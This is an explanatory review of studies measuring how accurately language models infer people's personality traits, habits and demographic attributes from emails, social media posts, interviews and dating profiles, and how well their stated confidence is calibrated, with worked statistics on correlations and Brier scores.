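# How accurately language models infer a person's traits and habits from digital records, and how far their stated confidence can be trusted

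## What is inferred, and how accuracy and confidence are measured

Language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT, learn from very large amounts of text to predict how a given text continues. They can also draw conclusions about people from records such as emails, browsing histories, posts, purchases, and conversations with the assistant itself. These records are digital traces, meaning that people produce them through ordinary use of a device or service, not to describe themselves. An inference is a claim about the person that goes beyond what the record states, and models often attach a confidence score to it. Researchers have tested such inferences on many types of record, but their results are hard to compare without knowing what kind of claim the model made, what the researchers checked it against, and how well someone would have scored without reading the record.

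Shaikh, Sapkota and colleagues (2025), in *Creating General User Models from Computer Use*, had 18 people export their last 200 emails and fed these one at a time to Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight language model. The system wrote short statements about the mailbox's owner and rated its confidence in each from 1 to 10. In one statement, it described the owner as probably a frequent traveller, because they had engaged with emails about airline transfer bonuses and credit card rewards. In another, it described the owner as proactive about managing notifications and subscriptions. When the paper's first author ran the system on their own computer, it listed them as a Ph.D. student.

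### Attributes, habits and traits

An attribute is a fact about a person that someone could in principle look up. For example, a university's register shows whether a person is a Ph.D. student.

Frequent travel is a habit, meaning a behaviour that a person repeats in similar circumstances. Habits take longer to check. One airline email proves little, because airlines also send offers to people who rarely fly, and one flight proves little more. A count of trips over months is better evidence. Trips taken after the model has made its claim are better still, because they cannot have been in the record it used.

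"Proactive about managing notifications" comes close to describing a trait, a lasting tendency of character that people have to different degrees, but it could also describe one afternoon of unsubscribing. Psychologists mostly work with five broad traits, the Big Five: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. No official record lists a person's traits, so researchers ask the person to fill in a questionnaire, or ask people who know them, and treat the answers as the truth, although self-reports are an imperfect standard. A trait score is also meaningful only in comparison with other people, unlike a fact such as being a Ph.D. student.

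A system can do well on one kind of claim and badly on another, so a careful evaluation needs several standards. *Inverse Theory of Mind Modeling for Content Recommendation* (2026), which studies profiles that a model builds from browsing, uses four. It compares profiles inferred from the Amazon shopping sessions of 46 people with each user's next actions, the product categories in sessions withheld from the model, Big Five scores, and a survey of shopping attitudes. Few datasets allow this. Those that researchers commonly use for recommender systems record behaviour without psychological measurements, while those built for personality research tend to pair trait scores with text and leave out behaviour.

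Some researchers avoid this problem by inventing the people. In *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents*, Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2025) wrote synthetic personas and had research agents, programs that browse the web on a user's behalf, look things up for them. Using only the addresses visited and the timing of the visits, a language model recovered up to 19 of 32 personal characteristics with high accuracy. The researchers know exactly which inferences are correct because they wrote the personas. However, no real person left the traces, and an agent that visits 70 to 140 domains for a single query does not browse the way people do.

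### How a model draws the inference

*When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Park and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who asks an assistant to help her write to her manager for sick leave. She hasn't mentioned her position at work, how she gets on with the manager or what illness she has, but a model can plausibly infer something about all three. The paper splits inference into two steps. A system first extracts facts that the messages contain, such as that she woke up with a fever again and that she can still send the client handoff tonight. From these it then derives statements that the messages do not contain, such as that she may feel pressure to work while ill. In the paper's illustration, that statement has a confidence of 78%.

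The email contains very little information about Alice's health or rank, so the model relies on general knowledge from its training about how workplaces function and who tends to write which sort of email. Its inference is therefore partly a claim about people like Alice, and it will tend to be wrong for someone unlike them.

A language model needs no special training to infer personality. *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models* (Marengo, Montag and Settanni, 2025) uses a single prompt. The prompt begins with short descriptions of the Big Five traits (someone high in extraversion is talkative, sociable, energetic), then gives a year of one person's Facebook entries in date order, and ends with an instruction to rate the person from 1 to 7 on each trait. It includes no examples of people whose scores the researchers already knew, so any link the model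 makes between holiday photos and extraversion comes from its training text. Researchers call inference without such examples zero-shot inference.

Older systems learned the link between records and traits from people whose traits had already been measured. Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013), in *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, used data from over 58,000 volunteers who supplied their Facebook likes, detailed demographic profiles and psychological test results. They compressed the likes into a smaller set of dimensions and then fitted regressions, equations that weight each dimension by how well it predicts a known outcome. A model of this type can predict only what has already been measured in a large group, but its probabilities are based on counted outcomes. A language model needs no labelled group and can produce claims that no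 questionnaire covers. For example, the system that Shaikh and colleagues built inferred that one mailbox owner was annoyed by notifications from Academia.edu. But nothing in the prompt ties the system's confidence to an observed frequency.

### Percentage correct, and correct compared with what

For attributes, the natural measure is the percentage of correct guesses, but it means little without the base rate, the share of the group that has the attribute. Of the 1,214 Italian Facebook users whom Marengo and colleagues studied, 74.4% were women, so someone who answered "woman" every time without reading the posts would be right 74.4% of the time. A model that guessed sex correctly for 75% of that sample would have gained almost no accuracy from the posts, while one that reached 87% would have closed about half the gap between 74.4% and 100%.

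Free-form statements are worse in this respect because they have no obvious base rate. For example, participants in the email study marked as true a statement that the owner knew investing carries risks, including the loss of money, which is true of nearly everybody with an email account. Shaikh and colleagues recognized the problem and compared their full system with stripped-down versions. Participants judged 76.15% of the full system's statements true, against 73% to 74% for versions that could not look up earlier statements about the owner, a difference well within the margin of error. But they preferred the full system when they ranked the outputs against each other, so the percentage of true statements did not reflect a difference in quality that participants could see.

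### Reading a correlation

Traits come in degrees, so studies usually report the correlation, written r, between the model's scores and the measure taken as the truth. It runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means that the two rise together in a perfect straight line. Most people find an r of 0.3 hard to interpret without a translation into more familiar terms.

Take two people at random and ask which of them scores higher on, say, extraversion. How often does the model put them in the right order? Statisticians have a quantity for this, Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. If P is the share in the right order, tau equals P − (1 − P), or 2P − 1. For scores that follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, *The Bivariate Normal Copula* (2009) gives tau as (2/π) · arcsin(r). Putting the two together:

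P = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

At r = 0.3 the model orders about 60% of pairs correctly, and at r = 0.5 about 67%, compared with 50% by chance.

In *What Correlations Mean for Individual People*, Mõttus (2022) splits people at the median on both measures. At r = 0.25, someone in the upper half on one measure has a 58.1% chance of being in the upper half on the other. (The formula above gives 58.0%, since for normal distributions this chance equals the share of correctly ordered pairs.) Mõttus prefers to sort people into thirds (low, medium and high) because most people are near the middle and a median split hides that. The table lists these figures next to the share of correctly ordered pairs, with Mõttus's examples of measures that correlate about that strongly.

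| r | Two measures that correlate about this strongly | Pairs in the right order | Top third on one measure, also top third on the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | unrelated measures | 50% | 33% |
| 0.15 | a parent's trait and their child's | 55% | 39% |
| 0.25 | conscientiousness and job performance | 58% | 44% |
| 0.50 | self-rating and rating by someone who knows the person well | 67% | 55% |
| 0.70 | two different questionnaires for neuroticism | 75% | 66% |
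| 0.90 | the same questionnaire two weeks apart | 86% | 80% |

At r = 0.25, most of the people a model places in the top third do not belong there. Of those it places in the middle third, 34.3% belong there, barely more than the 33.3% expected by chance.

The row for 0.50 is a useful benchmark because we wouldn't expect a model to agree with people about themselves much better than their friends do. *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.42 between model ratings of psychiatric symptoms and people's own, close to the 0.43 to 0.45 found between other people's ratings and self-report. This is a strong result for the field, though the model used diaries, in which people talk about themselves, rather than records such as shopping histories.

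A correlation measures whether the model puts people in the right order but not whether their scores are right, so rating everyone two points too low would not reduce it. *From direct scoring to cue integration* (2026), a study of personality scores from spoken answers, therefore argues for also reporting the size of the errors and comparing them with the errors that result from giving everyone the group's average.

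How accurate the models look in the Facebook study depends on the comparison. Marengo and colleagues compared the models' errors with those of random guesses between 1 and 7, and the best model estimates had smaller errors on all five traits. But random guesses are easy to beat because their scatter adds error. Guessing the midpoint, 4, for everyone removes the scatter and lowers the average squared error by at least 3 (the variance of an even spread between 1 and 7). For conscientiousness, random guessing had an average squared error of 6.26, so guessing 4 for all 1,214 people would have had an error of at most 3.26, compared with 5.22 for the combined models. For extraversion, guessing 4 would have had an error of at most 2.61, compared with 3.09 for the best model estimate. The models rated people as much less conscientious, and somewhat more extraverted, than those people rated themselves.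 The models' scores still correlated positively with self-reports on both traits, so they gave some information about how people ranked but very little about the level of each person's score.

### Repeatability and validity

A measurement is repeatable if it gives the same result every time, and valid if it agrees with what it is meant to measure. A model that always gives the same answer can look trustworthy without being valid, just as a bathroom scale can read five kilos too high every time.

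Marengo and colleagues measured both. They sent each prompt ten times to GPT-4o and to Gemini 1.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced. On a scale where 1 means identical answers, agreement between single runs ranged from 0.64 to 0.98, depending on the model and trait, and Gemini was more consistent. When the researchers averaged scores over runs and over both years of posts, the correlations between the two models' scores ranged from 0.58 for neuroticism to 0.83 for extraversion. The combined scores of both models correlated with the users' own questionnaire answers at 0.13 to 0.23.

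The two models can make the same mistake because they read the same posts and probably learned similar stereotypes from similar text. Their agreement is evidence that the posts contain something that models trained on a lot of text associate with extraversion, but it is much weaker evidence that the person is extraverted.

The low validity may be partly due to the questionnaire. Marengo and colleagues asked only two questions per trait, and people's answers to the two were often inconsistent. Cronbach's alpha, the usual index of internal consistency, was 0.70 for extraversion and only 0.32 for agreeableness. Random error in the questionnaire scores lowers every correlation with them. If a questionnaire has reliability R, even a perfect measure of the trait can correlate with it at no more than the square root of R, so the ceiling is 0.84 for extraversion and 0.57 for agreeableness. Dividing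 an observed correlation by its ceiling estimates the correlation with an error-free questionnaire. This raises the correlation for agreeableness from 0.14 to 0.24, and the corrected correlations for the five traits range from 0.18 to 0.31.

The corrected correlation is higher but still small. The correction may even be too large, because alpha tends to understate the reliability of a short scale whose two questions deliberately cover different sides of a trait. As Mõttus points out, correcting the correlation also does not change the uncertainty about where each individual stands.

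### Confidence: calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

Stated confidence can be judged separately on calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely the confidence matches the share of claims that turn out true. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a hundred predictions, each with a confidence of 0.8, of which eighty should be correct. Discrimination is the degree to which true claims receive higher confidence than false ones. One can measure it by repeatedly drawing a true and a false claim at random and counting how often the true one has the higher confidence, with ties counting half. A result of 50% means the confidence scores are no better than chance at separating true claims from false ones.

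Guo and colleagues measure calibration by sorting predictions into bins by confidence, such as 0.8 to 0.9 and 0.9 to 1.0. For each bin, they calculate the gap between the average confidence and the share of predictions that were correct. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin, and zero is perfect. They found that an image-recognition network from 2016 was more accurate than a small one from 1998 but much worse calibrated, with an average confidence well above its accuracy.

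The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination in one number, and a lower score is better. It is the average, over all claims, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false.

Suppose a model makes ten inferences about someone, each with a stated confidence of 0.9, and six are true. The squared error is (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 for each true inference and 0.9² = 0.81 for each false one, so the Brier score is (6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.81)/10 = 0.33. If the model had stated 0.6 for each instead, the squared errors would be 0.16 and 0.36, the Brier score would be 0.24, and the expected calibration error would fall from 0.3 to zero. A reader still couldn't tell which four inferences to reject, because all ten would have the same stated confidence.

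If the model instead states 0.8 for the six true claims and 0.3 for the four false ones, it sorts them perfectly and the Brier score drops to 0.06. The expected calibration error rises to 0.24, however, because the claims at 0.8 were all true and the claims at 0.3 were all false. These scores are still more useful than a flat 0.6, so a low calibration error alone is weak evidence that a model's confidence is useful. Miscalibration is also easier to fix than poor sorting. A sample of checked claims can show that 0.9 should be read as 0.6, and Guo and colleagues describe several ways to make such corrections. These corrections cannot separate true claims from false ones that have the same score.

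A Brier score, like a percentage, should be compared with a base rate. If a share p of the claims is true, giving every claim a confidence of p produces a Brier score of p(1 − p), which for six in ten is the 0.24 above. In the email study, the full system had a Brier score of 0.17 ± 0.03, and Shaikh and colleagues call it well calibrated. Participants had judged 76.15% of the statements true, so a confidence of 0.76 on every statement would have given 0.18. By this measure, the individual confidence scores added almost nothing. They may have ranked the statements better than this suggests. Participants judged every statement with the top confidence of 10 to be true, and the researchers found that almost all of the calibration error came from scores that were too low, which raises the Brier score even when the ranking is good.

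## Personality scores from Facebook likes and posts

Researchers predicted personality from Facebook data several years before language models could. Much of this work relied on myPersonality, a Facebook application that gave users a real personality test with immediate feedback and let them donate their profile data to research. Many did, so researchers could compare users' Facebook activity with their test answers.

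### Likes, friends and spouses

*Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* starts with a table that has a row for each of 58,466 users and a column for each of 55,814 likes. A cell holds a 1 if that user clicked that like and a 0 otherwise. Fewer than one cell in 300 holds a 1. Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel reduced the columns to 100 dimensions, each a pattern of likes that tend to occur together. They fitted their regressions to nine tenths of the users, tested them on the rest, and rotated the groups until every user had been in the test group once.

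Predicted openness correlated with the questionnaire scores at 0.43 and predicted extraversion at 0.40. The correlations for the other three traits were at most 0.30. Kosinski and colleagues point out that the openness figure is close to the questionnaire's own repeatability, since the openness scores of people who took it twice correlated at only 0.50. The two figures are close partly because the questionnaire had only 20 questions for five traits, which limited its repeatability. For the other traits, the correlations were about half the questionnaire's repeatability.

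Some of the links between likes and traits look arbitrary. For example, people who liked Hello Kitty tended to be high in openness and low in conscientiousness and agreeableness. A regression finds such links in the data, but a language model would probably not infer them.

Two years later, Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell (2015), in *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans*, compared predictions from likes with the judgements of people who knew the user. The study used 86,220 volunteers and a 100-question questionnaire. The computer's predictions correlated with self-reports at 0.56, and Facebook friends' ratings at 0.49. By the formula for correctly ordered pairs, the computer would put 69% of pairs in the right order and the friends 66%. According to the University of Cambridge, in *Facebook's Infection*, the computer needed 10 likes to be more accurate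 than a work colleague, 70 for a friend or roommate, 150 for a parent or sibling and 300 for a spouse. The average user had about 227 likes.

The comparison favours the computer in one respect, because its equations were fitted to people's answers to this same questionnaire, while a friend describes what the user seems to be like. But that doesn't easily explain why the computer's ratings also predicted outcomes such as substance use and physical health better than the friends' ratings did, and predicted some outcomes better than the users' own ratings.

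Other studies mostly found weaker correlations. *Predicting the Big 5 personality traits from digital footprints on social media* (Azucar, Marengo and Settanni, 2018) pooled published results and found average correlations from 0.29 for agreeableness to 0.40 for extraversion. For Facebook data alone, *Digital Phenotyping of Big Five Personality Traits* (Marengo and Montag, 2020) found an average of 0.34, which corresponds to ranking 61% of pairs of people in the right order. In both reviews, accuracy improved when the models also used demographic facts and several kinds of data.

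### Ratings without training

All of these systems needed a large group of people with known scores. Peters and Matz (2024), in *Large language models can infer psychological dispositions of social media users*, tested whether a language model could infer personality without one. They drew 1,000 adults from the 2007 to 2012 myPersonality data, all of whom had answered the full 100 questions and written at least 200 status updates. The average age was 24, and 63% were women. Peters and Matz gave the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each person's last 200 updates in batches of 20, with a short instruction to rate the Big Five traits from 1 to 5. They repeated this three times and averaged the scores.

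The models' personality scores correlated with self-reports at an average of 0.27 for GPT-3.5 and 0.31 for GPT-4. GPT-4 did best on openness (0.33) and worst on conscientiousness (0.26). It was slightly ahead of GPT-3.5 on every trait, though none of those differences was statistically significant. Peters and Matz cite a model that other researchers had trained to predict personality from Facebook text, which averaged 0.37. The GPT models were less accurate without task-specific training, but anyone with access to a chatbot could now get most of that accuracy without collecting questionnaires. A large part of the GPT models' accuracy came from as few as 20 updates, which at 17 words each is about a page of writing.

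For conscientiousness, agreeableness and neuroticism, the models' ratings of men were further from self-reports than their ratings of women. On the questionnaire, women scored clearly higher than men on neuroticism and slightly higher on agreeableness. Both models rated women higher on every trait except neuroticism, where their ratings of men and women did not differ significantly. Relative to the spread of scores, the gap in agreeableness was about six times as large in the models' ratings as in the users' own answers. Errors varied less consistently with age. GPT-3.5 made larger errors for older users on openness and conscientiousness and smaller ones on agreeableness, while GPT-4 showed no significant age differences in error.

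The correlations were about the same for men and women, however, so the models ranked people within each group about equally well. The error was in the level of the scores. Peters and Matz could not tell whether it came from stereotypes in the training text or from real differences in how men and women write on Facebook.

Peters and Matz also had ratings by Facebook friends for 68 of the users. These ratings correlated with self-reports at 0.30 on average, and GPT-4's scores correlated with the friends' ratings at 0.28. They conclude that the models are on a par with human observers, but 68 people are too few to establish this, because a correlation of 0.30 in a sample of that size is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.07 to 0.50. The friends had also answered only ten questions, and in the larger study by Youyou and colleagues, friends' ratings correlated with self-reports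 at 0.49.

In this small sample, the models' ratings of conscientiousness agreed more with the friends' ratings than either did with the users' own. Perhaps the models are better at reproducing the impression someone makes on others than at predicting how that person would answer a questionnaire.

### Two years of Italian posts

The study by Marengo and colleagues uses newer models and more recent posts. They recruited 1,214 Italian Facebook users in spring 2018, nearly three quarters of them between 18 and 25. On average, users had made 35 posts in the year before they answered the questionnaire and 59 in the year before that. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro rated each year's posts separately, so the researchers could check whether a person got similar scores from different posts.

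The table shows the results by trait. The column for agreement between years uses the average of both models, and the column for agreement between models uses the average of both years. The last two columns combine both models and both years, before and after correction for random error in the questionnaire. All correlations control for sex and age.

| Trait | Models' average rating, compared with self-reports | Agreement between years | Agreement between models | Correlation with self-report | Corrected correlation |
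|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | too high | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| Agreeableness | too low | 0.51 | 0.76 | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| Conscientiousness | too low | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| Neuroticism | close | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| Openness | close | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.31 |

The errors in average scores mostly match those of the earlier study, in which GPT-4 also rated people as less agreeable, less conscientious and more extraverted than they rated themselves. Marengo and colleagues suggest that the models misread certain cues or that people express themselves in a peculiar way on Facebook. Both could be true. Few people post about paying their bills on time, so a model may find little evidence of conscientiousness even in a very conscientious person's posts. Some people may also rate themselves too favorably on the questionnaire. Whatever the cause, someone with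 a sample of known scores could correct the averages by adding a constant to every rating of a trait, but this would not change how people rank.

A correct average does not show that the individual ratings are accurate. The models' average rating for neuroticism was close to the self-reported average, but this trait had the lowest correlation between the models' ratings and the self-reports. Giving everyone the midpoint of the scale would have produced a smaller average squared error for neuroticism (at most 2.09, against 2.17 for the combined ratings), as it would have for conscientiousness and extraversion.

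Posts from the earlier year predicted the questionnaire results as well as posts from the later year. For both years, the combined models' correlation with self-reports was about 0.15, averaged over the five traits. The earlier year had more posts, which may have made up for the longer gap between the posts and the questionnaire. Still, if the models had mainly picked up passing moods, the posts closest to the questionnaire should have predicted it better.

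The scores were also moderately stable, with correlations of 0.44 to 0.60 from one year to the next. Marengo and colleagues take this as support for the view that personality is stable and shows in everyday language. The correlations are consistent with that view, but they could also arise because people keep posting about the same topics. Someone who shares football results and charity appeals one year will probably do so the next, and would get similar scores both times even if the models were wrong about how such posts relate to personality.

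### Why the models agree with each other more than with the person

On every trait, GPT-4o and Gemini agreed with each other more closely than their combined scores agreed from one year to the next. Marengo and colleagues infer that changes in what people post affect the scores more than the choice of model does, and the results support this. They also suggest that the two models pick up similar personality-relevant signals, but that is harder to show from agreement alone.

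For two Italian users picked at random, GPT-4o and Gemini would agree on which one is more extraverted about 81% of the time, but their combined rating would match the order of the users' own answers only about 57% of the time. Agreement from a second model is therefore weak confirmation, because both models rely on the same posts. If someone posts only on nights out, both ratings are based on those nights alone.

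Unreliable answers to the questionnaire explain only a little of this gap, because correcting for them raises the correlation for extraversion from 0.23 to 0.27. People may also be wrong about themselves in ways the correction does not account for. The agreement between models and friends on conscientiousness is limited evidence of this, since it comes from 68 people and one trait.

Neither Facebook study asked the models how confident they were, and both prompts requested only numbers. The Italian results suggest that consistency across repeated runs is a poor substitute for stated confidence. Gemini was most consistent on agreeableness, where single runs agreed at 0.98, but those ratings correlated with self-reports at only 0.13.

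### What averaging can and cannot do

Marengo and colleagues recommend averaging over repeated runs, models and years. How much this helps depends on how similar the ratings already are. Suppose that k ratings correlate with one another at ρ and that each correlates with the questionnaire at r. If the ratings have the same spread, their average correlates with the questionnaire at

r · √(k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ))

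Averaging the ratings helps most when they differ a lot (ρ is low), because their separate errors cancel out. Any error they share stays in the average, so averaging nearly identical ratings helps little.

In the Italian study, one model's ratings from one year of posts correlated with self-reports at 0.14, averaged over traits, models and years. Adding the other model's ratings raised the correlation to 0.15, adding the other year raised it to 0.16, and adding both raised it to 0.17. The extra year helped more because ratings from different years agreed less than ratings from different models. With both added, about one more pair of people in a hundred would be ranked in the correct order on a trait.

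The formula also gives a rough estimate of how much more data would help. For extraversion, each year's combined rating correlated with self-reports at about 0.20, and the years correlated with each other at 0.57. From these figures, the formula predicts a correlation with self-reports of 0.23 for the average of two years, which is what the researchers found, and only 0.26 for the average of an unlimited number of such years. Having an unlimited number of models rate the two years of posts would raise the correlation from 0.23 to 0.24, if the models all agreed with one another as closely as GPT-4o and Gemini did. A larger gain would have to come from models that make different mistakes, or from records that reveal other aspects of the person.

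Repeating the same prompt is useful mainly when a model's ratings vary between runs. Averaging ten runs should raise the correlation for GPT-4o's conscientiousness ratings by about 20% compared with a single run. For Gemini's agreeableness ratings, the gain would be about 1%.

### Interviews, diaries and streams of thought

People choose what to put on Facebook, and many post very little. Text they produce for a study could be more informative, but the results so far conflict.

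Results were disappointing when Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Personality Inference in Large Language Models Using Real-World Conversations*, gave interviews with 555 American adults to four models, GPT-4.1-Mini, GPT-5-Mini and two open-weight models from Meta and DeepSeek. The interviews covered daily activities, a difficult experience, ways of handling emotions, and one good and one bad event. The analysis includes the 518 people who gave complete answers to a ten-question personality test. The highest correlation was 0.27, on a single question about whether the person tends to be lazy. The highest for a whole trait was 0.25, for GPT-4.1-Mini on conscientiousness. According to Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Alignment on Personality Inference from Real-World Interview Data*, the same model reached 0.13 on agreeableness and less than 0.07 on the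 other three traits, including 0.04 on extraversion, which is one of the easier traits to infer from Facebook.

Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, got much better results. They had seven commercial models score the Big Five in two samples, one of people who recorded their spontaneous stream of thought and one of people who kept daily video diaries. The scores agreed with self-reports about as well as ratings by other people usually do, or better, and did as well as or better than scores from models trained for the purpose. They also predicted daily behaviour and mental health. The models differed in accuracy, and the average of their scores agreed best with self-reports.

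Differences in questionnaire length explain part of the spread between studies. The Italian study had two questions per trait, while Peters and Matz had twenty. Correcting the Italian correlations for the short questionnaire's unreliability raises their average from 0.17 to 0.25, a little over halfway to GPT-4's 0.31. The rest of the gap may come from the number of posts, the language, or Marengo and colleagues' controls for sex and age. The interviews also came with only two questions per trait, but unreliability can't plausibly explain their weak results. Their correlation of 0.04 on extraversion would rise to 0.25 only if the questionnaire's reliability were below 0.03, and even the least reliable scale in the Italian study had 0.32.

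Averaging over models doesn't explain the difference either. In the interview study, the models' trait ratings agreed with one another at 0.54 to 0.76 when they answered directly. By the formula above, averaging three such models would improve a correlation by at most a fifth, which would turn 0.04 into 0.05. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered their agreement to between 0.11 and 0.34 and did not consistently improve accuracy.

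The kind of text is a more likely reason. An interview records what someone says on one day about a few events. Zhu and colleagues describe a participant who had just had a week full of recruitment events, group activities and meetings with friends. The model rated this person's extraversion at 4.5 out of 5, while the person's own score was 2.0. A busy week is weak evidence of a sociable character, and in daily diaries unusual days can average out. This can hardly be the whole explanation, since the streams of thought also worked well. But in those, people talked about whatever was on their minds, while interviewees all answered the same questions, many about hardship, which may have made people with different personalities sound more alike.

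More text of the same kind helped only up to a point. When Zhu and colleagues shortened the interview transcripts they gave GPT-4.1-Mini, the first 100 words were nearly useless, but the first 1,000 gave higher correlations than the full interviews, which averaged almost 3,000 words.

The low correlations may also understate what the same models could have inferred from the original interviews, because the researchers removed punctuation and common English words from the transcripts. They used a standard software library whose list of common words includes "no" and "not". If the models received the text in that state, "I was not nervous" would have become "nervous". This kind of cleaning suits older methods that count words, but a language model depends on the words it removes.

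Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues trained several smaller models on the interview transcripts, but the best correlation was still only 0.255, for openness. This suggests that the difficulty lies partly in the interviews or the questionnaire, not just in a lack of training, although 518 people is a small sample compared with the 58,000 in the first study of likes.

It is less clear how much a better model would help. GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5 was small, and on the interviews GPT-4.1-Mini did better than the newer GPT-5-Mini. But both Mini models are small, cheap versions, and GPT-5-Mini, the newest model named in any of these papers' results, dates from 2025. A stronger model might make better use of weak cues, for example to tell a sociable week from a sociable person. It would still have only 35 Facebook entries from the average Italian user's most recent year.

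## Age, education, income and other attributes from written posts and profiles

Attributes such as age and income should be easier to check than personality, but few collections of posts include these facts about their writers. For *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) therefore inferred them by hand. They spent about 112 hours reading 520 Reddit profiles, with 5,814 comments from 2012 to early 2016, and noting what they could tell about each user's sex, age, location, place of birth, relationship status, education, occupation and income.

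For each label, they rated from 1 to 5 how certain they were and how hard it had been to find. They could search the web for the harder ones and see which Reddit forum a comment came from, while the models saw only the comments. They kept the 1,066 of 1,184 labels they were at least "quite certain" about, and asked nine models for three ranked guesses at each.

GPT-4 was the most accurate model, with a correct first guess for 85.5% of the labels and a correct answer among its three guesses for 95.2%. In one of the researchers' examples, a user complains about waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work, and GPT-4 infers that the user lives in Melbourne, where hook turns are common. Most labels were easier to infer than this, and the researchers put nearly three quarters of them in the two easiest grades. When they masked place names and other direct mentions, GPT-4's accuracy on location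 fell from about 86% to 55%. A good part of that accuracy therefore came from what users had openly written, but the model could still locate more than half of them from local slang and context.

The overall figure also depends on the mix of attributes. GPT-4's first guess was right for 97.8% of the labels for sex, 92.7% for place of birth, 91.5% for relationship status, 86.2% for location, 78.3% for age (within five years), 71.6% for occupation, 67.8% for education and 62.5% for income. Sex, location and relationship status make up 63% of the labels. If all eight attributes counted equally, the average would be 81%. The figure for three guesses is also inflated by the labels for sex, since three guesses will almost always include the right one.

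### Agreement with a reader

Each of these labels is what a careful reader concluded from the comments, and the reader could be wrong about the user. If a user joked about being retired and the reader took it seriously, GPT-4 could make the same mistake and be scored as correct.

The researchers also tested only about a quarter of the 4,160 possible facts (eight attributes for each of 520 users), because for the rest they found nothing in the comments or weren't certain enough of their labels. The 85.5% is therefore GPT-4's accuracy on facts that a person could also find, and it doesn't measure how often the model would produce a false answer about the other three quarters.

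Two readers who labelled the same profiles agreed on 222 of 246 labels and strongly disagreed on only 7. GPT-4 matched 92.7% of the labels they agreed on, so some of its apparent errors may have come from doubtful labels. Agreement between readers does not show that the labels were correct.

Staab and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on 1,900 Twitter authors, half of them women, whose gender the organizers of a public competition had labelled. GPT-4 was right for 90.2% of them, well above the 82.2% of the competition's best specialized system but below its own 97.8% on Reddit. Its lower accuracy on Twitter may come partly from differences between the platforms and partly from the Reddit test leaving out users whose sex the readers couldn't tell.

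*Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2026), presented at the language-technology conference ACL, describes a more ambitious system called AutoProfiler. It divides the work among several cooperating copies of a language model and doesn't need a list of attributes to look for. Using GPT-4, it produced an average of 86 attributes per person for 250 very active Reddit users. Two of the researchers reviewed 1,000 of its claims and judged that the users' posts supported every claim with a confidence of 4 or 5 out of 5. They had no outside facts about the users, so this is good evidence that the system seldom made things up, but weaker evidence that its descriptions were true.

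The confidence scores were of little use because 98% of the claims scored 4 or 5. If the 1,000 judged claims had the same mix, only about two of them scored 1 or 2, so the accuracies reported for those scores (85% and 88%) are practically meaningless. *Conf-Profile* (2025), which describes another profiling system, reports raw confidence scores so unevenly spread that the developers had to recalibrate them before using them as thresholds.

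Du and colleagues had better evidence for checking claims about Twitter users. They checked claims about academic researchers and Ph.D. students by hand against homepages and professional profiles. GPT-4's claims were correct 88% of the time for researchers and 90% for Ph.D. students, and GPT-5's were correct 90% and 91% of the time. For public figures, they gave a separate copy of GPT-4 the person's real name and asked it whether each claim matched its information about them. It accepted 86% of GPT-4's claims and 89% of GPT-5's, although it may make the same errors as the model that produced the claims. Academics are probably easier to profile than most people, because they tend to post about the work their homepages describe.

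In a third test, on 300 invented people, AutoProfiler with GPT-5 was 95.7% accurate for sex, 89.7% for location, 84.8% for age, 83.5% for education and 78.9% for income. Dividing the work among several agents instead of using a single prompt raised average accuracy across eight attributes by about nine percentage points. Replacing GPT-4 with GPT-5 in the single prompt raised it by only between two and three.

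The researchers also replaced a tenth of each invented person's comments with comments by other people. GPT-4's accuracy fell by no more than 1.5 points on any attribute. But the replacements came from random strangers, so their clues would rarely have agreed with one another. A family member who regularly uses someone's account would leave more consistent false clues.

### When the commonest answer beats the model

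A 2024 experiment tested GPT-3.5-turbo on essays that people had written for their OKCupid dating profiles in 2012, about 300 words per person. The researchers took people's own answers about themselves as the truth, rather than labels assigned by readers. Most of the tests used 300 profiles. The researchers recorded the probability the model gave to each possible answer, and compared the model with two simple alternatives: always naming the most common answer, and always giving each answer's share of the population as its probability.

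Their Brier scores add up the squared errors for all possible answers, so they run from 0 to 2. For a question with two answers, they are double the Brier score described earlier.

| Attribute | Accuracy of the commonest answer | Accuracy of GPT-3.5 | Brier score of population shares | Brier score of GPT-3.5 | Brier score after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 50.4% | 86% | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
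| Education | 55.6% | 79% | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| Ethnicity | 60.2% | 82% | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| Age (up to 30, or over) | 53.2% | 66% | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.31 |
| Sexuality | 93.0% | 67% | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Average | 62.5% | 76% | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.24 |

The model scored 66% on age and 67% on sexuality. Always giving the most common answer (second column) would have scored 13 points lower on age but 26 points higher on sexuality.

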